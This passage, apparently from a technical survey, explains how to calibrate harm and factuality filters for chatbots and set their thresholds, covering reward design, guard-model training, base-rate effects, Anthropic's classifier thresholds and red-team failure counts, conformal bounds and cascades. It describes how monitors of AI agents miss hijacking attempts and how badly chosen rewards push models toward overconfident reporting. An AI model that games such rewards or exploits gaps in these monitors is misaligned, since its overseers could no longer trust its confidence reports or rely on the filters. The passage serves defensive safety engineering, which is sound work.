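In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to a factuality filter. They formed the groups by automatically clustering questions and answers with similar text. They fitted the correction on 80% of each dataset (about 14,000 labeled answers for trivia questions) and tested it on the rest. The correction improved results on most datasets and measures. Because the researchers split the data at random, the experiment does not show whether the correction still works under a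 distribution shift.

Their results also show that no correction can do much for an uninformative score. About 69% of the trivia answers were right, so assigning every answer a 69% probability would have given a Brier score of 0.214. After multicalibration, a score based on asking a model whether the answer contradicted itself reached only 0.213. P(True) reached 0.182, and comparing the answer with ten others reached 0.143. When Valentin and colleagues combined all ten of their scores with a logistic regression, fitted on the same labeled answers, the Brier score fell to 0.111. An operator with thousands of labeled answers can therefore gain more by combining different scores than by correcting one.

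### Rewards that make honest confidence pay

A developer who can retrain the model can also change its ranking. One approach is reinforcement learning in which the model writes an answer and a confidence $c$, and the reward depends on both. The reward should make honesty the best policy. The Brier score has this property, which makes it a "proper scoring rule", and a common reward builds on it:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2,$$

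where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns $2c - c^2$ and a wrong one loses $c^2$. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is $q^2 - (c - q)^2$, which is highest at $c = q$. With a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average and stating 1.0 earns 0.40. A reward that looks just as sensible, earning $c$ for a right answer and losing $c$ for a wrong one, has an expected value of $c(2q - 1)$. Stating 1.0 is then the best choice for any answer that is more likely right than wrong, so training would teach overconfidence.

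The first term of $R$, which rewards being right, is also needed because a model scored only on the Brier penalty could get the maximum reward by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Under the full $R$, an honest model's average reward is $q^2$, so better answers earn more.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with this reward and compared it with other corrections on five sets of factual questions:

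| Method | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.357 | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| P(True) | 0.340 | 39.7% | 24.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 69.4% | 24.5% |
| Temperature chosen for each input | 0.166 | 53.4% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning on graded confidence targets | 0.226 | 7.3% | 21.1% |
| Training with the reward | 0.036 | 3.2% | 27.4% |

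Temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE but still left most wrong answers with a confidence above 50%. Training with the reward almost eliminated these confident errors without making the answers worse. Because most of the answers were wrong, a model could get that result just by always reporting low confidence. In another evaluation from the same study, however, the trained model got 35.8% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.166. A constant confidence equal to its accuracy would have scored 0.230, so the trained model's confidence does separate right answers from wrong ones. All these tests used factual questions, so they don't show whether the model would stay calibrated when writing code or working as an agent.

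Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it was uncertain. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, it averages $7q - 2$ points without the marker and $3.5q$ with it, so writing the marker gives a higher average score when $q$ is below 57%. The marker works like a threshold that the developer sets during training and the operator can't change afterwards.

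Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% to 59%, so about four in ten errors still had no warning. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of that gain probably came from better formatting, since the share of replies with a proper final answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

### Confidence values that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, so a reward for honest low confidence has little effect on a model that almost never expresses low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in three open reasoning models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their stated confidence stayed near a few high values even when they were wrong.

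The paper makes this precise. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes confidence value $i$, $\eta_i$ the logit behind it, $u_i$ the average reward for writing it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

The left side is the push that training gives to value $i$. If the model writes "0.3" once in 1,000 responses, the push is only a thousandth of the difference in reward, even if 0.3 is the right number.

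Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and gave every response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 or 0). If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.7 for the right ones and 0.2 for the wrong ones. The average target is still 0.4, the success rate, but the targets also train the model to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones when it can distinguish them. The researchers also drew equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learned the confidence targets from all the responses but learned reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it would not imitate its own mistakes.

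All the training questions were mathematical. The researchers tested Qwen3 8B on eight sets of mathematics problems and, to test distribution shift, on eight sets of general questions. In the table, "reward" means reinforcement learning with the reward $R$.

| Training | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 0.719 | 46.9% | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 14.2% | 0.799 | 25.5% | 0.612 |
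| Reward only | 14.5% | 0.824 | 31.2% | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reward | 8.6% | 0.863 | 18.2% | 0.713 |

The combination scored best on every measure. It also raised AUROC, which no single rescaling formula could have done. Wang and colleagues found that results changed in the same direction with four other reinforcement learning methods. The improvement carried over only partly to general questions, where all five methods still had an average ECE of 17% to 19% after CalibSFT. An operator would therefore have to test the confidence on live questions and probably rescale it.

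On general questions, CalibSFT alone cut the ECE by almost half but lowered AUROC. A filter that withheld the least confident answers would probably have caught fewer errors after this training than before.

These experiments all used answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. The same rewards could train a guard model if labels based on a written policy replaced the program, but neither paper tested that.

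### A guard model trained to doubt itself

Pham and colleagues used a different kind of training for harm filters. They trained Qwen3Guard 0.6B on their 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, to produce UniGuard. One part of the training makes the model's internal representations of a case more similar across formats, which mainly improves its verdicts, and another part corrects its confidence.

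For each version of a case, let $c$ be the model's confidence in its verdict and $r$ the average probability that it gives to the correct label on other versions of the same case. The calibration loss is

$$0.2\,\max(0,\; c - r - 0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\; r - c - 0.05)^2.$$

If the model is 95% confident about an agent log but assigns only 60% probability to the correct label when the same case appears as a conversation, the loss is $0.2 \times 0.30^2 = 0.018$. If the two figures are swapped, the loss is 0.009. Overconfidence is penalized twice as heavily because a confident error can let harm through, while an underconfident verdict only sends a case to a reviewer.

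This loss is not a proper scoring rule. Its target is the model's own performance on other versions, so a confidently wrong verdict on one version gets almost no calibration penalty if the model is confidently right about the others. The ordinary classification loss has to correct that mistake. The unequal weights also favour understating confidence. If a developer applied them directly to right and wrong verdicts, without the 0.05 margins, a model that was right 80% of the time would minimise its loss by stating 67% confidence.

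The researchers compared this loss with other corrections on the three benchmarks of agent logs and written policies where existing guard models had failed. The training data contained agent logs in other layouts and no written policies, so all three tests involve a shift in format or policy. Every row of the table uses the same basic training, and the F1 scores differ by little more than two points, so the rows differ mainly in confidence.

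| Correction | ATBench: ECE | PolicyGuardBench: ECE | DynaBench: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Contextual calibration | 17.6% | 18.6% | 9.8% |
| Thermometer | 9.1% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| UniGuard's loss | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

UniGuard's loss gave the lowest ECE on all three. Thermometer, an earlier method that trains a second model to choose a temperature for each input, came close without changing how the guard model was trained. On ordinary prompts and replies, UniGuard had almost the same ECE as the model it started from. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the improvement extends to new kinds of harm, and they warn that their synthetic agent logs may be simpler than real ones.

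The model that would have sent reviewers about three in five cases, when they expected one in five, was trained without this loss. Pham and colleagues ran the same test on the model trained with it. For each model, they used 100 held-out cases from their own dataset to choose the threshold with the best F1 among those that let the filter decide at least 80% of inputs.

| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
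|---|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically, with the loss | 73.3% | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Decided automatically, without it | 34.1% | 41.9% | 40.7% |
| F1 on those cases, with the loss | 75.0% | 67.2% | 82.3% |
| F1 on those cases, without it | 87.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% |

With the loss, the threshold came close to its target on formats the model had not seen, and reviewers would have received only 22% to 27% of the cases, which is a large practical gain for planning a review team.

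The F1 scores are harder to interpret. The model without the loss made better automatic decisions on all three benchmarks, but it decided only the cases that were easiest for it. Pham and colleagues did not compare the two models at the same share of automatic decisions. With a lower threshold, the model without the loss might have matched the other model's workload and accuracy. The test therefore supports the claim that the loss makes the threshold transfer better, but not that it makes the score better at identifying errors. An operator can check the second claim by setting the thresholds so that both models defer the same number of labeled cases, then counting the errors in each model's automatic decisions.

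## Setting the threshold

The operator has to choose the score at which the filter blocks content, even when the scores rank content well and give accurate probabilities. If the probabilities are accurate, the operator can calculate this threshold by weighing the harm of blocking harmless content against the harm of letting harmful content through. Another method is to limit the share of harmless traffic that the filter may block and set the threshold to meet that limit, which requires only a good ranking.

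### A threshold from costs

Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of blocking a harmless message (a false positive) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through (a false negative, or miss). If a message has a probability $p$ of being harmful, blocking it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average and passing it costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 0.01. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't have to estimate how bad either error is in absolute terms. The same reasoning produces the confidence targets that determine when a model should answer and when it should abstain.

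A factuality filter usually scores how likely an answer is to be right, so its rule is reversed. It releases the answer if its confidence is at least $C_{FN}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$. If releasing a wrong answer is four times as bad as withholding a right one, the threshold is 0.8.

The ratio depends on the harm. An operator might treat a missed insult as twice as bad as a false block, which puts the threshold at 0.33. The same operator might treat missed instructions for a weapon as a million times as bad, which puts the threshold at about one in a million. A filter that follows the formula therefore needs a separate score and threshold for each category. The formula is hard to use for the gravest harms, because checking that a score of one in a million is accurate would take many millions of labeled messages.

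Even a threshold of 0.01 requires accurate probability estimates. The filter should pass a message with a true probability of 0.005 and block one with 0.02, so an error of one percentage point can reverse the decision. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) that Lek and colleagues measured for any guard model on any dataset was 1.9%.

The base rate causes a larger error, because scores calibrated on a balanced test overstate the risk when harm is rare. If only one live message in 10,000 is harmful, a score of 0.99 from such a guard model corresponds to a probability of harm of 99/(99 + 9,999), or about 0.0098. That is just below the threshold of 0.01, so the filter should let the message pass. The threshold corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.9902. An operator who blocked every message with an uncorrected score above 0.01 would block a large part of the harmless traffic.

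### What the base rate does to the flags

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of which are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 90 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its 10,089 flags are right. If the operator could lower the false positive rate to 0.05% without losing recall, the filter would make about 500 false flags, and about 15% of its flags would be right. A stricter threshold normally lowers recall too, so the table includes a version that catches only 60% of harmful exchanges. The last column counts each false block as 1 and each miss as 99.

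| Filter | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of flags that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 9,900 |
| Recall 90%, false positive rate 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10,989 |
| Recall 90%, false positive rate 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% | 1,490 |
| Recall 60%, false positive rate 0.05% | 60 | 500 | 11% | 4,460 |

The filter with a 1% false positive rate is worse than no filter, given how the operator weighs misses against false blocks. It would break even only if each miss were at least 111 times as bad as a false block. The stricter filter is well worth having even if it misses 40% of the harm.

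*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula. With base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 1% of the images are synthetic, 57% of the flags from the study's best single detector would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble of several detectors. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high, while its recall, inferred from these figures, was only about 6% higher in relative terms. The ensemble could easily look like the better choice on a balanced test, where false positives weigh much less.

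The formula is accurate only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the traffic changes, and they may not. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tested classifiers that look for flaws in the files that automate software projects. One classifier had a precision of 88% on a balanced benchmark, which the formula converts to 46% if 10% of the cases are flawed. On older files, 31.5% of which were flawed, the formula predicted a precision of 77.9%, but the measured precision was 71.7%, and the false positive rate had risen from 9.5% to 14.9%.

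Factuality filters usually face a much higher base rate than harm filters. If 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate is right about 96% of the time when it flags an answer. An operator who has run a factuality filter successfully can therefore badly overestimate how often a harm filter with the same error rates will be right when it flags something.

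### Fixing the false positive rate

The second procedure does not use probabilities. The operator scores a sample of harmless messages from live traffic, sorts them by score, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of them scores above it. If the limit is 1% and the sample has 10,000 messages, 100 of them score above the threshold. The operator then measures recall on harmful examples at that threshold.

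If harm is rare, the operator hardly needs to label the sample. With one harmful message in 10,000, the share of all traffic that the filter flags differs from its false positive rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. The difference is negligible if the limit on the false positive rate is 1%, but it matters if the limit is 0.05%, where the filter with 90% recall would flag 0.059% of traffic.

Comparing the harm from each kind of error still helps in choosing the limit. In the example with 100 harmful exchanges in a million, an extra percentage point on the false positive rate does as much damage as 101 points of lost recall. Recall can't fall by more than 100 points, so a limit of 1% can't be right for that operator. To work this out, the operator needs only a rough base rate and a rough ratio between the harm from a missed harmful exchange and the harm from a false positive, not an accurate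 probability for every message.

### How Anthropic set its thresholds

Two papers from Anthropic show the procedure in production. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm filter for the company's chatbot, Claude. One classifier checks the user's input, and another scores the reply as Claude writes it. The researchers built an early version to be hard to get past and accepted the resulting false alarms. That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was useful only as an experiment.

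For a later version, which targeted chemical weapons, they tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the combination that caught the most attempts to get past the safeguards while staying within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded chatbot on conversations with several turns from WildChat, a public collection of real chats
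- a false positive rate of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse.

The guarded chatbot refused more than 95% of automatically generated attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude's traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so given sampling error, the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. A version built by the same method for a broader policy, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. The increase in refusals thus depends on the policy as well as the classifier. Sharma and colleagues also found that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, which can't be seen in an average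 over all traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set most of their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat. In a system that passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, they set the first threshold much lower, because a flag there doesn't block anything. They then compared four systems on production traffic:

| System | Refusals on production traffic |
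|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and reply classifiers | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the input | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% |
| Final production system | 0.050% |

The first two systems used the 0.1% setting directly, and the third used it for its second classifier. All three refused less production traffic than that, by factors of 1.4 to 2.8. A public dataset is therefore enough to set the threshold roughly, but the operator has to measure the actual refusal rate on live traffic. For the final system, Anthropic measured it with a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the classifiers scored real exchanges without blocking any.

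Cunningham and colleagues compare their flag rate of 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%. The new design can't account for most of that difference, because the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in their own comparison. The threshold, the underlying models and the counting method also changed. Both flag rates include any harmful exchanges that the filter rightly stopped, and neither paper reports the share of flags that were correct.

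### Reasoning and recall at low false positive rates

At such strict limits, only the messages with the highest scores matter. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments at Apple that a guard model can be more accurate overall and still do worse at these limits. The experiments tested models that either gave a verdict directly or wrote out their reasoning first. In one task, the models labeled prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. In the other, they judged whether an answer was faithful to the source passages supplied with it. In both modes, the score was the probability of the verdict word.

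The clearest result came from Llama 3 8B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on safety examples with written reasoning. Their figures imply an average accuracy of 80.6% with reasoning and 76.9% without it. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the model caught 13.8% of the unsafe text with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, the model had a recall of 76.9%, but its false positive rate was 15.3%, far more than a busy service could accept. Limiting the false positive rate to 5% reduced recall to 46.0%, and limiting it to 3% reduced recall to 32.2%. With a limit of 1%, recall was zero on two of the nine test sets.

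Reasoning pushed most scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for wrong verdicts. Without reasoning, many scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tended to have less extreme scores.

For example, suppose a test has 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages, and the filter may wrongly flag at most 1% of the harmless ones, or 10 messages. With reasoning, a guard model gives a score of exactly 1 to 80 of the harmful messages and 30 of the harmless ones, and 0 to the rest. Its accuracy is 95%, but no threshold separates the 30 harmless messages from the 80 harmful ones, so the filter has to let all 110 through. Without reasoning, the same model catches 75 harmful messages at a threshold of 0.5 and wrongly flags 80 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 90%. If 45 harmful and 10 harmless messages score above 0.8, raising the threshold to 0.8 gives a recall of 45% within the limit.

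To see how the polarization arises, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The average over all the false positives also climbed steadily to nearly 100%. Some of that climb is expected because a false positive by definition ends above 50%, but that doesn't explain why the scores ended so close to 100%.

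Models without safety fine-tuning showed the same pattern less consistently. The table gives averages over the nine safety test sets, with recall measured at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column gives the average of the scores from the two modes.

| Model | Accuracy: direct | Accuracy: reasoning | Recall: direct | Recall: reasoning | Recall: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
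| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

Reasoning lowered recall for all five models, though by only about two points for two of them. It raised accuracy substantially only for the smallest model. Fine-tuning the model in the second row on written reasoning lowered its recall with reasoning from 29.5% to 13.8%, but raised its recall without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0%. An operator who buys a reasoning guard model should therefore test it with reasoning switched off.

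Stated confidence did worse still. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared the stated number with the probability of the verdict word. These are the recalls at a 1% false positive rate on four of the test sets, with the average over all nine:

| Test set | Probability: direct | Probability: reasoning | Stated: direct | Stated: reasoning |
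|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 46.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| OpenAI moderation, prompts | 23.2% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 29.0% |
| BeaverTails, replies | 20.0% | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| XSTest, replies | 94.9% | 73.1% | 0% | 42.3% |
| Average of nine | 30.6% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence caught no harmful messages on five of the nine test sets. Stated confidence and the verdict word's probability ranked the examples similarly overall, so the likely problem is that the model writes only a few different numbers. If more than 1% of harmless messages share the highest number, any threshold that flags anything will exceed the 1% limit on false alarms. With reasoning, the two scores performed almost equally on average, and stated confidence was better on three test sets. The verdict word's probability is therefore better mainly when the model doesn't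 reason.

Averaging the scores a model gives with and without reasoning can separate tied messages. If a harmful and a harmless message both score 0.99 with reasoning but 0.8 and 0.4 without it, their averages are 0.90 and 0.70. On one set of questions about Covid research, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of the unfaithful answers without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped here because its false positive rate was low, at 2.4% even with a threshold of 0.5. Chegini and colleagues say that the average consistently matches or beats the better mode on faithfulness. On safety, the average did worse than the verdict without reasoning for two of the five models and better for the other three, but by at most 1.3 points, a small gain for the extra computation that reasoning requires.

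They also told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a certain percentage sure. When the instruction set this threshold at 90%, QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct verdicts still did better overall.

These recalls are somewhat optimistic because they use whatever threshold gives exactly a 1% false positive rate on each test set. A deployed filter has one threshold, and its developers have to choose it before seeing the traffic. Labeling errors also matter more than usual. If 2% of the messages labeled harmless are really harmful, a perfect guard model would give them top scores and appear to fail at a 1% limit. Neither problem obviously favours one mode over the other, so the comparison between modes is more trustworthy than the individual figures.

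### A second case, with images

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports more extreme polarization in a guard model for chatbots that handle images. The model has 3 billion parameters and writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. Its scores were at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, and at a false positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Rounding may explain some of this, because Na ran the models in bfloat16, a number format in which any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. An operator can avoid such ties by storing the log-odds instead of the probability, but the resulting order among the top scores may not be useful.

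*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that verify what an AI agent remembers. Two of the models produced scores so close to binary that the researchers gave up on tuning a threshold and used the more probable verdict. They could tune a threshold only for the third model, whose scores were graded.

Na's alternative is ResponseGuard, a model with 2 billion parameters that computes a probability of harm in a single pass. Its ECE was 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced that to 1.5%. On replies, it had a slightly higher F1 score than the reasoning model (77.3% against 76.6%) and took 68 milliseconds instead of about 10 seconds. On prompts, the reasoning model had the higher F1 score (78.7% against 75.9%). When Na had the reasoning model write its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, which suggests that the reasoning contributed little to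 the verdicts.

The study is weaker evidence about thresholds than Reasoning's Razor. Its two guard models differ in more than reasoning, and Na, who developed ResponseGuard, doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at the 1% limit. The results show that the reasoning model's score fails at that limit, but not how well ResponseGuard does.

### Counting false positives in the filter as it runs

ResponseGuard is fast enough to check a reply after every sentence, which gives it more chances to block a harmless one. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, independently of one another, it will stop 18% of harmless 20-sentence replies. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but it can still be large. With a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished and 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose that threshold to stop harm early, and a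 public service would need one that blocks far fewer harmless replies. An operator who wants to limit the share of replies blocked has to measure it on whole replies, running every check that the live filter would run. Anthropic's newer classifiers reduce the problem by averaging the score over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't end a reply.

The software that reports the rates can also be wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined a published set of 21 classifiers meant to keep AI agents safe. The original code had estimated the error rates at a given threshold by interpolating between points on the ROC curve instead of counting errors. For one classifier it reported a false positive rate of 50%, but a direct count found 23 false positives among 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%. The correct procedure is to apply the threshold to every harmless case and count the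 flags, treating ties as the live filter does.

A language model that returns only a verdict also has a hidden threshold, which the prompt can move. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested models that look for mistakes in written reasoning. When the context included an earlier round of finding and repairing mistakes, the models raised fewer false alarms, but the rate at which they caught real mistakes also fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Discrimination did not detectably improve, so the main change was in how readily the models objected. The shift was beneficial in this case because most of the original false alarms were objections that the models had made up. In another filter, the same shift could let harmful content through. An operator should therefore measure the false positive rate with the same instructions and conversation history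 that the model will have in use.

### What a sample can guarantee

If 100 of 10,000 harmless messages lie above the threshold, the false positive rate in the sample is 1%, but the true rate could be higher. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, work out a guarantee for this case. Their detectors learn only what safe text looks like and flag whatever differs from it, so harmless examples are all they have for setting a threshold. The guarantee rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of scores in a sample can be from the true one. For a target rate $q$ and $m$ independent harmless messages, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

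$$\text{true false positive rate} \le q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 messages and 95% confidence, the second term is 1.4 percentage points, so a target of 1% guarantees only that the true rate is at most 2.4%. The term is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.14 points takes a million messages.

The inequality is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once and doesn't account for how rare the flags are. An exact binomial bound covers a single threshold and gives the highest true rate consistent with so few flags in a sample this large. It also holds when the operator uses the same sample to set the threshold, provided the operator fixes in advance the number of messages allowed above it. The table gives both upper bounds for 10,000 harmless messages at 95% confidence.

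| Messages flagged | Rate in the sample | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.36% | 1.18% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 1.41% | 0.11% |
| 0 | 0% | 1.36% | 0.03% |

An operator who needs 95% confidence that the true flag rate is at most 1% can allow no more than 83 flags in a sample of 10,000, rather than 100. If the true rate must be at most 0.05%, the operator can allow only one flag.

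Both bounds require independent messages, and 10,000 messages from 500 long conversations carry much less information than 10,000 from separate users. *Memory Is a Derivation* handles this by setting the threshold on all the conversations but one, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this for every conversation. The messages must also be new to the guard model, since it may give unusually low scores to harmless text from its training data.

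Conformal methods give a similar guarantee by ranking scores. Suppose the operator scores 9,999 harmless messages and flags any new message that scores above the 100th highest of them. If the next harmless message comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top 100 and is flagged is therefore at most 1%, however badly calibrated the scores are.

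The 1% is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. Setting the threshold at the highest score among 1,999 harmless messages keeps the average false-positive rate to 0.05%, but about one sample in 20 would give a threshold with a true rate above 0.15%. An operator who will set the threshold once and keep it should calculate the binomial bound as well.

The conformal argument fails if the next message comes from a different source. Chen and colleagues tested their detectors on two kinds of harmless text absent from the training data. The false positive rate on this text was between 12% and 92%, depending on the language model. Correcting the scores with a small labeled sample reduced the rate to at most 4.1%, but the sample came from the same two kinds of text, so another unfamiliar kind could cause the same failure.

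Adding a second rule can also break a guarantee. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses thresholds to decide when a reasoning model should stop and answer and when it should give up. Its guarantee limits the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The paper calls this share the false positive rate, though the term usually means something else. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the rule for giving up then removes one wrong answer and 36 right ones. The share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 14% (9 of 63). The guarantee holds only if the second rule removes at least as large a proportion of the wrong answers as of the right ones. According to the paper, a distribution shift also tends to break every guarantee of this kind.

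### Misses need their own evidence

None of these guarantees covers recall. A filter that flags 1% of all messages at random has a false positive rate of 1% and misses 99% of the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues note that controlling false positives doesn't bound misses. At a false positive rate of 5%, their two methods caught between 26% and 72% of the unsafe examples, depending on the language model. An older method caught between 2% and 12%, though its false positive guarantee would have been the same.

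The same filter can also miss much more of one kind of harm than another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 as a monitor for AI agents. It missed 15% of one set of rule violations while blocking 9% of acceptable actions. On a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent, it missed 46% of the attempts while blocking 10% of acceptable actions. An operator who looked only at the rate of false blocks would not have noticed that the filter missed far more of the hijacking attempts.

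An operator can bound a filter's miss rate by applying the binomial calculation to harmful examples. If the filter misses 30 of 300, its true miss rate is at most 13% with 95% confidence. But this assumes that future harmful messages resemble the 300, and people trying to get past the filter have a reason to write messages unlike them.

Anthropic therefore also paid outsiders to try to defeat its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design (0.019 per thousand) and one in 198,000 on the final system (0.005 per thousand). One failure is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the final system's true rate could be as high as 0.024 per thousand, above the earlier design's measured rate. But people learn from failed attempts, so the attempts aren't independent and this upper bound is only approximate.

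## Handling cases the score cannot settle

A filter could reasonably block or allow a message that scores close to the threshold, and moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The operator can instead send such messages to a stronger classifier or a person to decide, which is called deferral. A chain of classifiers in which each defers to the next is called a cascade.

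### How a cascade divides the work

In a simple cascade for a harm filter, a classifier that uses little compute scores each message. The filter passes messages that score below 0.3 and blocks those above 0.9. Messages in between go to a stronger classifier or a person, or the system refuses to answer them.

If the first classifier uses $c_1$ units of compute per message, the stronger one uses $c_2$, and the filter defers a share $e$ of messages to the stronger one, the average compute per message is $c_1 + e\,c_2$. With $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = 20$ and 10% of messages deferred, the cascade uses an average of 3 units per message, compared with 20 if the stronger classifier checked every message.

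Refusal is the easiest fallback to implement. In a harm filter that already blocks scores above 0.9, also refusing those between 0.3 and 0.9 has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.3. Refusal makes more sense in a factuality filter, where "I don't know" is a useful reply. Wen, Yao and colleagues surveyed such refusals in *Know Your Limits* (2025) and found that most methods refuse when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. They argue that a system should also consider whether the question has an answer and whether answering it fits human values, and that confidence captures neither well. For example, a model asked when "the bank" closes may be very confident about one branch's hours when the user meant another branch.

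Every cascade has a built-in gap, because the second stage can correct only the cases it receives. Suppose the cheap classifier decides 800 of 1,000 messages by itself and gets 40 of them wrong. Even a perfect second stage leaves those 40 errors in place, so the cascade can't be more than 96% accurate. In general,

$$\text{errors out of reach} = \text{share decided by the first stage} \times \text{its error rate on that share}.$$

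A better second stage does not correct errors that the first stage makes with high confidence, such as a myth that a model has learned as fact.

### A video filter that defers when unsure

*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari et al., 2026) describes a cascade that sorts videos into six harmful categories and a safe one. First, a probe on the activations of a small vision-language model gives each category a probability. If the highest probability reaches the threshold, the filter accepts that category. Otherwise, a second program writes a caption for each frame, and the vision-language model reasons in writing about the video, the captions and the probe's probabilities before it gives a verdict.

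The default threshold is 0.9, although 0.6 gave the best accuracy on the validation set. The first three columns below come from that set, and the last is the share decided multiplied by the error rate.

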